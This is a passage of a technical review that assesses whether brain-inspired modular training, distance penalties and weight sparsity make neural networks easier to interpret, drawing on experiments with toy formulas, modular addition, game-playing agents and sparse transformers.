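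Gradient descent would have to move the job from the left-hand unit to the right-hand one gradually. If the units simply pass on their input, the signal through each one is the product of its two weights. For the right-hand unit to carry 20% of the signal, both of its weights must be about 0.45, which contributes 0.9 to the penalty. The left-hand unit needs weights of about 0.89 to carry the other 80%, which contributes 3.6. The total is then 4.5, up from 4 at the start. Gradient descent moves only in directions that reduce the loss, so the job stays on the left. Swapping the two units lowers the penalty to 2 in one step.

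Swapping can also get stuck because it works on one layer at a time. A module on the left side of three successive layers might fit better on the right, but moving its units in just one layer would lengthen their connections to the other two.

The team tested the ingredients separately on a network with two outputs, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃ and x₁x₄ − x₂x₃. L1 alone gave a sparse network without clear modules. Adding the distance penalty or the swaps made the drawing easier to follow, and adding both made it simplest, with two parallel modules. When the team deleted the smallest weights, the two networks trained with the distance penalty kept their accuracy best, and swaps made little difference. The swaps therefore seem to help mainly with the layout.

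### Formulas with known parts

The first demonstrations used formulas whose structure the team already knew. In each case, the network learned to calculate the formula's results from random numbers between −1 and 1.

| What the network learned to calculate | What the drawing showed |
|---|---|
| x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³ | Two separate parts, one for each output |
| x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃² | Three active units in one layer, one for each square |
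| √((x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)²) | One active unit in a late layer, which closely followed the sum under the root |

So few weights remained that the team could write down how the networks did the arithmetic. One network approximated x² as −1.33x + 1.84s(1.53x), where s(x) = x/(1 + e^(−x)) is the function that each unit applies. This formula gives 0.98 when x is 1 and 0.83 when x is −1, while the exact answer is 1 in both cases. The approximation is rough, but a person can check it with a calculator.

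Another network learned to sort points into two interlocking crescents and ended up using only six hidden units. The team removed its remaining weights one at a time, redrew the boundary between the two classes, and found that removing any of them could cause errors. This is better evidence than a drawing of the network alone, because it shows that every visible connection mattered.

### Three modules for addition

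Addition modulo 59 works like a clock with 59 hours, so 40 + 30 is 11. The network represented each number as a list of 32 adjustable values (an embedding) and passed the two lists through two hidden layers. After training with BIMT, it solved every problem correctly, and a drawing of the network looked like a tree with three main branches.

Each branch used its own part of the embedding. In two of them, the numbers from 0 to 58 lay on a circle, and in the third they formed a three-dimensional bow tie. Earlier researchers had also found circles in networks trained on this kind of task, but only after processing the activity mathematically. In the BIMT network, the circles were visible in the values of individual units. The team thinks this is probably because the L1 part of the penalty also applied to the embeddings.

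When the team disabled one module at a time, accuracy fell from 100% to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on the module. A majority vote among three reliable voters should survive the loss of one, because the other two still agree, so the team's comparison to majority voting does not seem to fit these results.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, offer an explanation that fits better, although they did not use BIMT. In their model, each circle gives every possible answer k to the problem a + b a score:

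cos(2πf(k − a − b)/59)

The frequency f is the number of times the sequence from 0 to 58 wraps around the circle. The right answer scores 1 on every circle. With a single circle of frequency 1, the answers on either side of it score 0.994, so a slight inaccuracy is enough to cause an error. If the network adds the score from a second circle of frequency 11, the right answer gets 2 and the highest-scoring wrong answer gets 1.77. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of circles needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. They also note that networks can work with one circle but rarely use just one.

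If the BIMT modules work this way, each adds partial evidence about every answer, and removing one reduces the right answer's lead over the others. The modules are therefore visible but not independent, so a researcher can study one circle separately but needs all three to explain any particular answer. The experiment also does not show three functional modules, because the network performed only one task.

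The drawing also depends on the random starting weights. When the team added random changes to these weights, with a standard deviation of one millionth, the modules mostly stayed in the same positions, but the connections between the last hidden layer and the output changed considerably. Other random starts gave different trees, usually with an odd number of modules. The team takes the odd numbers as support for the voting explanation, but the partial-evidence explanation is also consistent with them.

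### Nine units for permutations

In another test, the network learned to identify which of the 24 possible rearrangements of four objects has the same effect as doing two given rearrangements in sequence. After training, only nine of the embedding units were still active.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) had proposed that networks solve such problems by representing each rearrangement as a matrix, a square table of numbers, and multiplying the matrices. Rearrangements of four objects can be written as 3 × 3 matrices, which have nine entries, so *Seeing is Believing* presents the nine active units as an exact match with this theory.

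The match is probably a coincidence. One of the nine units records only whether a rearrangement takes an even or an odd number of exchanges between two objects. No weighted sum of the nine matrix entries gives that value, so the nine units cannot simply be the nine entries in another form. The team also searched for a linear conversion from the matrices to the learned embedding. From each of 100 random starting points, the best conversion they found left an error of 0.56, where 0 would be a perfect match. They suggest that the network may combine several matrix representations.

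They also noticed that some units responded to cosets, sets of related rearrangements such as all those that put a certain object in a certain place. In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) later found such units throughout ordinary networks that combined rearrangements of five or six objects. They found no evidence that the networks multiplied matrices, apart from the simple even-or-odd case, and most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) then argued that the matrix and coset explanations were both incomplete. Their combined account was precise enough to guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on five objects.

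BIMT reduced the search to nine units, but researchers who know which units are active can still disagree about the algorithm, even when the network is small and mathematicians understand the task completely.

### A transformer and handwritten digits

The team also tried the method on a two-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models. The network received a number x, the product wx and a second number y, and had to compute wy without being given w. The drawing made it easy to see which units were active. Several units were correlated with w, but none determined it alone, and pairs of units stored it jointly and nonlinearly. A sparse drawing therefore does not guarantee that each quantity has its own unit.

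Transformers also restrict the swaps. Their layers read from and write to a shared set of values, so a swap in one place has to apply to all of those layers. Units in an attention head, which moves information between positions in the input, can swap only with units in the same head, although whole heads can also swap with each other. The team removed layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales activity at each layer, because it conflicts with sparsity. A small model worked without it, but a large one might not.

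For handwritten digits, the team arranged the units of each layer in a two-dimensional grid, which made the network three-dimensional and kept the pixels in their original positions. Training removed the connections from pixels at the edge of the image, which are always blank. It also placed the outputs for 1 and 7 side by side, probably because the digits look alike. A drawing of the network showed that most weights in the middle layer had become negative and most in the last layer positive, but it didn't explain how the network recognises a digit. The team suggests that the network rules digits out by detecting patterns that don't match, but they don't know why training produced this arrangement.

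### What readability cost

In the first version of *Seeing is Believing*, BIMT reduced accuracy on the digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. The published version gives averages over five runs of 98.5% without a penalty, 98.4% with L1 and 98.2% with BIMT. Those differences are about as large as the variation between runs. Accuracy stayed at 100% on the two algorithmic tasks and the crescents.

Accuracy fell more on the formula tasks. In the first version, loss rose about eightfold on the second formula task and elevenfold on the third. The five-run averages are similar, while L1 raised the loss by only 9% and 50% on the same tasks. The errors were still small. If the loss is the average squared error, the typical error on the third task rose from about 0.01 to 0.04, for results between 0 and 2.8. That wouldn't matter to someone who wanted a rough understanding of how a formula works, but a scientist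 who wanted precise predictions might prefer the less readable network.

The first version contained no measure of modularity. According to the published peer reviews of *Seeing is Believing*, a referee doubted that some of the networks had modules at all and asked for a score and repeated runs. The team added Q:

| Task | No penalty | L1 | BIMT |
|---|---|---|---|
| First formula task | 0.207 | 0.512 | 0.581 |
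| Second formula task | 0.151 | 0.456 | 0.543 |
| Third formula task | 0.145 | 0.328 | 0.392 |
| Two crescents | 0.291 | 0.289 | 0.338 |
| Addition modulo 59 | 0.194 | 0.435 | 0.535 |
| Rearranging four objects | 0.129 | 0.371 | 0.634 |
| Small transformer | 0.085 | 0.083 | 0.161 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.073 | 0.099 | 0.238 |

BIMT has the highest score on every task, but L1 alone accounts for 71 to 82% of the increase on the formulas and on addition. It accounts for about half on the rearrangements and little or none on the other three tasks, where Q stays fairly low even with BIMT. The team did not compare these scores with scores for shuffled networks, so some of the increase may come from having fewer connections. In their reply to the referee, they acknowledge they cannot tell whether sparsity or modularity caused the loss of performance.

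Q does not measure readability either. A swap changes a drawing without changing Q, and a network with a high Q can still be hard to follow. Liu, Gan and Tegmark judged readability by eye, on small networks and mostly on tasks whose structure they already knew. They did not test whether people who didn't know the formula could infer it from the drawing. Another referee noted that the digit network was already harder to read than the others, and expected larger networks to vary more from run to run. Nainani (2024) later used an automated search for circuits instead of visual inspection in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*.

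Swapping has also had mixed results outside BIMT. *KAN 2.0* (2024) used it to tidy up networks for two tasks with obvious parts. In the first, each of five outputs depended on its own pair of inputs, and swapping made the five modules visible in an ordinary network. The second task was to find the majority value in each of three groups of three inputs, then the majority of those three results. The ordinary network's first layer showed some signs of the groups, but its overall structure remained unclear with or without swapping.

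### Clusters in space and function

*Growing Brains* applied BIMT to a recurrent network that learned 20 tasks adapted from experiments on rodents and monkeys. The tasks shared steps, so units that specialised in a step could be useful for several tasks. The network's 400 hidden units sat on a 20 × 20 grid, and the penalty was the sum of an L1 term and a distance term. After training, about 100 units near the middle of the grid performed most of the computation.

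To find functional clusters, the researchers measured how much each unit's activity varied during each task and grouped units with similar profiles. Other researchers had already found such clusters in recurrent networks whose units had no positions.

The researchers used two measures to test whether units from the same cluster were also neighbours. The first was the share of units with no member of their own cluster among their eight neighbours on the grid, and the second was the average spatial size of the clusters. They then shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times, which is a good control for location because it changes where the units are without changing what they do. Only the BIMT network scored well below its shuffled versions on both measures.

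Most of the strong connections were short, but a second, smaller group spanned about 0.6 of the grid's width. The researchers think these probably link different modules, as long connections do in brains.

On this grid, BIMT also gave a better balance than L1 between accuracy and the number of active units or the total length of wiring. When the researchers placed the units on a line, or used a harder set of 84 tasks, the balance between accuracy and sparsity was only about as good as with L1. Functional clusters still formed in neighbouring positions on the 84 tasks. This is an important check because those tasks require units to work together, whereas a network can solve the original 20 tasks even if each hidden unit connects only to itself.

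The researchers did not disable any of the clusters. A unit's activity can vary during a task without contributing to the answer, so their evidence links a unit's location to its activity but doesn't show that each cluster has a separable job. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, show that groups of units chosen by activity do not always have separable jobs. They trained recurrent networks on 11 tasks of the same kind and used activity to assign units to two unrelated tasks. They then removed each group and calculated a score that is high when each removal harms only its own task. The score was 0.59 with one activation function but 0.00 with another, because in the second case removing each group did too much damage to the other group's task.

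In the second kind of network, even a search for the best way to divide the units raised the score to only 0.08. When Saha and colleagues removed patterns of activity spread over many units, the score reached 0.37. The two jobs were therefore partly separable, but not by sorting units into groups. Swapping alone could not have made those modules visible, because it moves units without changing each unit's mixture of jobs.

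## Do interpretability tools work better on networks trained this way?

The case for BIMT rested mainly on network drawings that a person could follow. Most interpretability researchers instead use tools that test a network's units one by one and don't need a readable drawing. Nainani ran one such tool on digit classifiers trained with and without BIMT. Anna Soligo, Pietro Ferraro and David Boyle looked for modules in small game-playing agents trained with a similar penalty. Both studies found benefits, but in Nainani's test, training with L1 alone gave most of the improvement over an ordinary network. Neither study checked whether people understood the networks better.

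### Searching for circuits in a digit classifier

Automated circuit discovery usually applies activation patching to each unit in turn and discards the units that make little difference. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the resulting circuits tend to have low faithfulness, meaning they reproduce the full model's behaviour poorly. A training method would be useful if it made these circuits more faithful or the search faster.

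Nainani trained five versions of a network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The dense version had no penalty. The other four used L1 alone, L1 with a distance penalty, L1 with swaps, and all three together (BIMT).

Nainani searched for two circuits, one that detects circles and one that detects straight lines. For circles, he paired images of 8 with images of 3, and images of 6 with images of 5, because the main difference within each pair is a closed loop. The search ran the network on a 3, replaced one unit's activity with its value for an 8, and measured how far the network's output scores (logits) still were from those for the 8. It kept the units in each layer that brought the scores closest. For straight lines, it used pairs such as 4 and 9.

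In the table, the logit difference is the gap between the whole network's scores and the circuit's, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Training | Logit difference | Connections absent from the circuit | Search time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circles | Dense | 8.94 ± 1.98 | 86.4% | 95.4 |
| Circles | L1 | 2.34 ± 0.49 | 95.5% | 94.3 |
| Circles | L1 and distance | 1.80 ± 0.29 | 98.2% | 94.3 |
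| Circles | L1 and swaps | 1.95 ± 0.28 | 96.3% | 94.8 |
| Circles | BIMT | 1.27 ± 0.18 | 98.6% | 93.8 |
| Straight lines | Dense | 7.12 ± 1.59 | 86.4% | 86.5 |
| Straight lines | L1 | 1.38 ± 0.27 | 95.6% | 86.1 |
| Straight lines | L1 and distance | 1.47 ± 0.32 | 98.1% | 86.5 |
| Straight lines | L1 and swaps | 1.69 ± 0.38 | 95.8% | 86.9 |
| Straight lines | BIMT | 1.33 ± 0.30 | 98.4% | 84.5 |

L1 alone provides 86% of BIMT's improvement over the dense network on circles and 99% on straight lines. BIMT still has a clear lead over L1 on circles, where their intervals don't overlap, but on straight lines the intervals overlap almost completely. Accuracy differed little even on circles, where the BIMT circuit classified 97.04% of the test images correctly and the L1 circuit 96.08%.

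Nainani calculated the intervals from 50 samples of 500 images each, but trained only one network with each method. The intervals therefore measure how much the results depend on the choice of images, but not how much they would change if the networks were retrained from a new random start.

The dense network's logit difference may be large partly because its scores are large. If every score doubles, the network still picks the same digits, but the logit difference doubles. L1 and BIMT shrink weights, which probably shrinks the scores as well. Dividing each difference by the typical size of that network's scores would make the comparison fairer.

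The search was only 0.6% faster with BIMT than with L1 on circles, and 1.8% faster on straight lines. Nainani attributes the faster search to sparsity, but a search that tries every unit has as many to try in a sparse network as in a dense one of the same size.

The figures for absent connections are also less informative than they look. The dense network's figure is the same for both behaviours, which would happen if the search kept a fixed number of units in each layer. If so, the differences between methods show how many connections training left among those units, not that fewer units carry out the behaviour.

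Counting connections can lead to the opposite conclusion from counting units. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, removed 70% or 90% of the weights from an image classifier and compared the circuits behind its decisions about individual classes. The pruned networks' circuits had about a third and a ninth as many weights, respectively, as the original network's, but slightly more nodes, which are the parts a reader has to interpret. Zhang trimmed the circuits until they all matched their own networks equally well, because a circuit can also look smaller if it is less faithful to its network.

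The swaps had a cost as well. They raised the memory needed for training by almost half and made training much longer.

Nainani's main caveat is that training for modularity may make a network so sparse that superposition affects every remaining unit. The search would then return a small circuit whose units nobody can label. Nainani left this question to future experiments. The image pairs cannot show that the first circuit detects circles in general. The units found with them separate an 8 from a 3 or a 6 from a 5, but might not respond to the loop in a 0.

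### Modules in game-playing agents

Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle worked with larger parts than single units in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*. They used reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agents played three games on small grids:

- In the key game, the agent had to reach the correct one of two keys on a 4 × 4 grid.
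- In the obstacle game, it had to reach a goal on a 4 × 4 grid without hitting any of three moving obstacles.
- The 3D obstacle game took place on a 3 × 3 × 2 grid, which added forward and backward moves.

Each agent received the positions of the objects relative to its own and chose a direction. The reward was 1 for success and 0 otherwise, so the average reward (the return) equals the success rate. The network that chose the moves had two hidden layers of 32 units.

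The distance penalty was:

λ Σ log((dᵢⱼ − 0.95)|wᵢⱼ| + 1)

Connections between neighbouring layers had lengths from 1 to about 1.41. Subtracting 0.95 leaves a factor between 0.05 and 0.46, so training pushes a small weight on the longest connection toward zero about nine times as hard as one on the shortest. When the team subtracted 1 instead, the shortest connections carried no penalty and the networks kept many of them.

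The logarithm makes the penalty smaller for one strong connection than for two weak ones with the same total weight. On the longest connections, two weights of 2 add 1.31 to the sum, while a single weight of 4 adds 1.05. Without the logarithm, the distance penalty would be the same for both. In the team's comparison with an L1 version, the logarithm gave better-separated modules at the same success rate.

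As in BIMT, the method periodically moved units within their layers to shorten the strongest connections. It introduced the penalty only after a fifth of training, when the agent had already learned something useful. It later deleted the weakest weights and units and trained the rest without a penalty.

As λ increased, the networks divided into one module for each axis of movement. The inputs and outputs also moved, so that the input for an object's horizontal position ended up near the outputs for moving left and right. In the key game, both modules stayed connected to the input that identified the correct key, which the agent needs to move along either axis.

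### An algorithm for finding the modules

The team wanted to find these modules automatically because judging drawings by eye is subjective and impractical for large networks. They started from the Louvain algorithm, a common method for dividing a network into groups with a high Q. The algorithm moves nodes between groups whenever a move raises Q, then treats each group as a single node and repeats.

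Louvain works badly on feedforward networks. Q, the modularity score it maximizes, compares each connection with what chance would produce if any two nodes could connect, but units in these networks connect only to adjacent layers. A module that runs from input to output therefore looks loosely connected, and Louvain tends to split it. Inputs are also a problem because many of them feed units in several modules.

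The adapted version leaves out the inputs at first, then adds each one to the group it is most strongly connected to. After that, it merges neighbouring groups as long as merging raises the sum of two scores.

Isolation is the share of a module's connection strength that stays inside the module:

I = W_inside / (W_inside + W_crossing)

If the connections inside a module have a total strength of 9 and those that cross its border total 1, its isolation is 0.9. The score for a whole network is the average over its modules, or 0 if it has only one module.

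The other score measures how well the modules match groups based on the units' activity. The team recorded every unit over 10,000 episodes (complete games), calculated the correlation between each pair, and ran Louvain on these correlations to get a second set of groups. The adjusted Rand index compares the two sets. It is 1 when they are identical and about 0 when they agree only as much as expected by chance.

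As the penalty increased from the weakest in the comparison to the strongest, average isolation rose from 0.78 to 0.95 and agreement with activity rose from 0.24 to 0.83. With standard Louvain, the same networks reached only 0.80 and 0.38.

That comparison favours the adapted algorithm because it chooses merges to maximise the same scores that the team used to judge it. Merging can also raise isolation simply because links between the modules become internal. Suppose two modules each have an internal strength of 10, and the only other connections are links between them with a total strength of 2. Each module has an isolation of 0.83, but merging them gives a module with an isolation of 1, whether or not the two do related jobs.

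*Transformer Connectomics* (2026) uses two checks that would help here. It uses the Louvain algorithm to group attention heads by how their activity is related, and measures how many heads with the same known role fall into one group. It then repeats the grouping after rewiring the graph so that each head keeps the same number of connections. Soligo and colleagues did not compare their agents with shuffled networks.

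The distance and relocation parts of the training method each increased isolation when tested separately, but by less as the penalty became stronger, probably because a very sparse network has separate pathways anyway. Only distance improved the agreement between the modules and the units' activity, and this effect grew with the penalty.

### What happened when the team disabled a module

To find out what each module did, Soligo and colleagues replaced all of its weights with −50, which effectively switches it off, and recorded another 10,000 episodes. They report results for three example networks.

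| Agent | Direction the module controlled | Share of moves in that direction, before and after | Success rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D obstacles | Forward/backward | 36% → 6% | 77% → 40% |
| 3D obstacles | Left/right | 43% → 6% | 77% → 45% |
| 3D obstacles | Up/down | 21% → 6% | 77% → 53% |
| Key, strong penalty | Up/down | 51% → 2% | 94% → 35% |
| Key, strong penalty | Left/right | 49% → 3% | 94% → 39% |
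| Key, weak penalty | Up/down | 50% → 5% | 99% → 40% |
| Key, weak penalty | Left/right | 50% → 28% | 99% → 16% |

The team highlights reductions of 83% to 95% in movement along one axis, and a smaller reduction of 42% in the agent with the weak penalty (44% when calculated from the recorded frequencies). For the 3D agent's up/down module, the reduction is about 72%. The modules therefore match the directions well, but not equally well in every agent.

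These reductions are in the share of moves rather than the number, and a damaged agent makes many more moves per episode. In the key game with the strong penalty, 38% of the intact agent's moves ended an episode, so an episode lasted about 2.6 moves. With the up/down module disabled, fewer than 2% of moves ended an episode, and an episode lasted about 54 moves. The agent made roughly 1.3 vertical moves per episode in both cases.

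The module still had a large effect on the agent's choices. An agent directly above or below the right key should keep moving vertically, but the damaged agent spent almost all its time moving left and right. Researchers could measure the effect more directly by disabling the module for a single move, starting from the same positions as the intact agent.

The team also notes that the share of moves ending in failure did not rise in the obstacle games, and concludes that the remaining modules could still make decisions. Longer episodes complicate this argument too, because they spread failures over more moves. With its forward/backward module disabled, the 3D agent failed on a smaller share of its moves than before, but the share of episodes ending in failure rose from 23% to 60%.

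Reversing the sign of every weight in a module did more damage than switching it off. The 3D agent's average success rate was 46% with one module off and 21% with one reversed. In the key game, the intact agent's up/down moves led to success 37 times as often as to failure. That ratio fell to 9 to 1 with the module off and 1 to 103 with it reversed. This is good evidence that the module steers the agent toward the key, since reversing it mostly steers the agent away.

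Part of the result follows from the wiring, since disabling a module that contains the only route to the up and down outputs has to affect those two moves. It is more interesting that training produced such an arrangement and that the algorithm could find it. The team did not disable random groups of the same size for comparison.

### The cost to the agents, and a flaw in Pong

At the penalty strength where modules first appeared, returns were 11.4% lower in the obstacle game and 12.5% lower in the 3D version, but only 0.8% lower in the key game. Training took 17% longer, mostly because of the penalty. The final networks had 89% to 96.5% fewer parameters than networks trained without the penalty, so they need less computation to run.

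The penalty also changed what the agents learned. In the obstacle games, stronger penalties made the networks rely more on the position of the goal and less on the obstacles, until they relied on the goal alone. Some of the clarity therefore came from learning a simpler and worse strategy. An explanation of such an agent may not apply to an ordinary agent that does avoid obstacles.

The method revealed a flaw in an agent that played Pong, a video game in which each player moves a paddle along one axis to return a ball. The agent's network formed only one module, and so few connections remained that the team could see the agent relied heavily on the position of its opponent's paddle. The opponent always followed the ball, so its paddle's position was a good indication of where the ball was. Relying on it could mislead the agent against an opponent that moved differently.

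The team then removed the opponent's position from the inputs and retrained the agent, which could still win every game. This is a useful example of an explanation leading to a repair, but other researchers had already found the same flaw in Pong agents with a different method, so it doesn't show that people would notice an unfamiliar flaw. The readable network was also sparse with a single module, so dividing the network into modules played no part.

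### Later tests on larger networks

A later experiment used a different spatial constraint on a vision transformer, a much larger kind of image classifier. The constraint came from *TopoNets* (2025), which arranges units on a grid and encourages neighbours to have similar weights:

α Σ ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

Here wᵢ and wⱼ are the lists of weights of two neighbouring units, and α sets the penalty's strength. The penalty is modelled on the maps found in the brain's cortex, where nearby neurons often respond to similar things, but it doesn't depend on the length of connections.

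Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, trained three networks at each of three penalty strengths to recognise 100 classes of object. For each of 20 classes, they picked the 16 units that responded most strongly to it. They copied these units' activity from an image of that class into the network while it processed an image of another class, and measured how much the score for the first class changed. They compared this change with the effect of copying the activity of 16 random units.

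| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the 16 chosen units relative to random ones | 1.68 | 2.79 |
| Selectivity of single units (1 = responds to one class only) | 0.234 | 0.236 |
| Accuracy | 61.2% | 59.6% |

The penalty concentrated more of the influence over an answer in a few strongly responding units, which should make patching more productive. But single units were no more selective than before, so labelling them would be no easier. Nainani cautioned about this kind of outcome, in which a circuit becomes more compact but its units don't become clearer.

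Ranka and colleagues describe the chosen units as spatial clusters, although they selected them by activity, not position. With the strongest penalty, the 16 units were only 6.1% closer together than in the ordinary network, where they were about as far apart as random units. A researcher could not have found them by looking for a patch on the grid. The improvement was smaller in a four-layer network, where the ratio never exceeded 1.42.

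The team also used a sparse autoencoder, a tool trained to represent a layer's activity as a combination of only a few features at a time. It needed 11% fewer active features at the strongest penalty. Less accurate networks also tended to need fewer, so the drop in accuracy may explain part of this result.

The evidence for language models is still mostly visual. *Topoformer* (2025) produced spatial maps in transformers trained on text and suggests they may improve interpretability, but it also reports that the maps' main dimensions were not easy to interpret.

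Modules can help a search without having separate jobs. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divided units into equal groups before training and rewarded networks for keeping their weights inside the groups:

C = (sum of squared weights inside groups) / (sum of all squared weights)

The units had no positions, so the experiment tested modularity without geometry. The team ran an image classifier with only one group of units switched on, then with only that group switched off. They also removed connections automatically to find the smallest circuit for each class. In the first version of their work, they concluded that the groups had specialised in different classes and that the circuits were smaller.

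Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues later dropped their claim about specialisation. In the revised abstract, they state that the modular models form smaller circuits but show no more task specialisation than others. Researchers often expect these two benefits together, but a modular network may leave less to search through even when its modules have no distinct jobs that a person could name.

### What "easier to interpret" meant

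Nainani considered a network easier to interpret if an automated search quickly found a sparse, faithful circuit. Soligo and colleagues used a broader standard that required modules to be separate, agree with the units' activity and control a recognisable kind of movement. This standard is closer to an explanation because it involves identifying what a module does. The games made it easier to meet, since the team already knew that movement along different axes could be handled separately.

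Circuit size is a reasonable proxy because it limits which checks are possible. A computer can test all 8,192 subsets of a circuit with 13 connections to see whether a smaller circuit would do, but a circuit with 400 connections has 2⁴⁰⁰ subsets, far too many to test (Senthil Kumar, 2026, *Circuit Condensation*). Senthil Kumar trained language models to concentrate a behaviour in fewer connections, without giving their units positions, and could then test every subset of 19 small circuits. In 11 of them, no smaller subset would do.

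Senthil Kumar also tested whether a circuit could predict the original model's mistakes. The concentrated circuits predicted them better than ordinary circuits of the same size in 10 of 11 comparisons. This test is demanding because a circuit can reproduce a model's correct answers by a different method but is less likely to make the same errors. Neither Nainani nor Soligo and colleagues reported such a test or an exhaustive search for smaller circuits.

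The largest gap in the research is whether people can understand these networks more easily. Soligo and colleagues discuss simulatability, which is how easily a person can predict a model's output from its input and an explanation. They suggest user studies as future work. Researchers could show one group of people an agent's modules and ask them to predict its next move in unfamiliar positions. A second group would do the same with an equally successful agent trained with L1, and the researchers could compare the groups' accuracy and speed.

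## Does the benefit come from spatial layout or from sparsity?

When Nainani compared digit classifiers, L1 regularisation alone accounted for most of BIMT's advantage, so a spatial network may be readable mainly because it has few connections left. To judge the layout fairly, we need to know how readable a network can become without one. The strongest results without a layout come from language models in which researchers forced most of the weights to zero. Other teams have arranged the units of language models on a sheet, but they usually left the models dense.

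### Transformers with mostly zero weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. They fixed the number of nonzero weights, whereas with an L1 penalty that number depends on training. After every training step, they kept the weights largest in magnitude in each weight matrix and set the others to zero. With a limit of two, for example, 0.9, −0.05, 0.3 and 0.02 become 0.9, 0, 0.3 and 0. The zeroed weights still receive updates, so one can return if it grows larger than a weight that was kept.

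Each model started dense, and the limit on nonzero weights tightened over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Only about a quarter of the units at each point in the network could be active at once. A model with so few connections is less likely to spread one concept over many units.

The team wrote 20 tasks in which the model had to choose between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, it had to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark, single or double, that had opened it. For each task, an automated search looked for the smallest set of nodes that could still perform it. A node is one neuron, or one channel through which a layer reads or writes, and an edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes. The search froze all nodes outside the set at their average activity, which removes information about the current input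 but keeps each node's usual contribution.

At a given task error, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. Some of this difference comes from the measure, because any set of nodes has fewer edges between them when most weights are zero. The team also ran two tests on the circuits:

- A circuit is sufficient if it can still perform the task when every node outside it is frozen.
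- A circuit is necessary if freezing only its own nodes, and leaving the rest of the network alone, ruins performance.

The circuits passed both tests. The researchers then spent about a day on each of three circuits, working out what the nodes did. The circuit for quotation marks had 12 nodes and nine edges. An early layer produces two signals, one that indicates any opening quotation mark and one that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

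Another circuit controls whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. It averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. Two open brackets in ten tokens (the pieces of text a model reads) give an average of 0.2, but two in 40 tokens give 0.05, which is lower than the average for one bracket in ten. From this, the researchers predicted that the model would mistake long nested lists for flat ones, an error they had not yet seen. The complete model made this mistake, as did dense models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence that the researchers understood the circuit than its small size alone.

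### Small circuits can mislead

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on short stories and counted nodes instead of edges. The sparse models still had smaller circuits than the dense model on two of three tasks. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

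Drori then ran the search on a nonsensical task, in which the model had to continue a sentence about a named person with "is" if the name was male and "when" if it was female. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about ten nodes. Freezing most of a network changes it so much that the search can build a circuit for a behaviour the intact model never had.

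Another test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first. During the search for circuits, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by using either name. When both people had the same gender, the full model still answered correctly 81% of the time, so it must usually have used the first name. Many of the circuits almost always got these sentences wrong.

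Drori froze nodes at zero rather than at their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but suspects that averages would have been more faithful. With averages, the pronoun task needed about 100 nodes. Drori attributes the problem to the search, not to the sparse training. This objection applies less to the bracket explanation, because its prediction held in the complete model. Small circuits from spatially trained networks need the same checks.

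### Explaining one weight at a time

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (July 2026) studied single weights rather than searching for circuits. They asked whether a short description could state when a given weight matters.

The method sets one weight to zero and records where the model's predictions change. A language model reads the most affected passages and writes up to 100 candidate rules, each a small program that marks places in a text, such as the Python keywords "import" and "from". To score a rule, the method restores the weight only at the marked places, then only at the unmarked ones, and measures what share of the increase in loss each restoration undoes. The score is the smaller of the first share and one minus the second. For example, if restoring the weight at the marked places undoes 90% of the increase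 and restoring it elsewhere undoes 10%, the score is 0.9. A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and marks no more than half of the text.

| Model | Share of weights that are zero | Weights explained on the text used to write the rule | Weights explained reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | about 99% | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model from Drori | about 98% | 21.4% | 9.6% |
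| Dense story model from Drori | none | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | none | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages are shares of the nonzero weights. The new text is an important test because most of the rules for dense models stopped working on it. The two story models are the best comparison because they have the same architecture and training stories.

Suppose each story model has room for a million weights. At these rates, the dense model has 15,000 explained weights and 985,000 unexplained ones. The sparse model has 20,000 nonzero weights, of which 1,920 are explained and 18,080 are not. Sparsity therefore helps mostly by leaving fewer weights to explain, though it also helps that a larger share of them is explained.

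Part of the gap may arise because deleting one weight from a dense model usually changes the loss so little that noise can hide the effect. Some weights may also fail the test because the rules look only at nearby tokens and cannot express an idea such as "this phrase refers to a person". A rule describes when a weight matters but not what it contributes. Changing the language model that wrote the rules changed the rates by up to about 30 percentage points, although the order of the four models stayed the same.

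The successful rules can be more precise than a label for a whole unit. For example, one neuron in the code model responds to numbers, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found separate rules for one-, two- and three-digit numbers among its nine input weights.

### What sparsity costs

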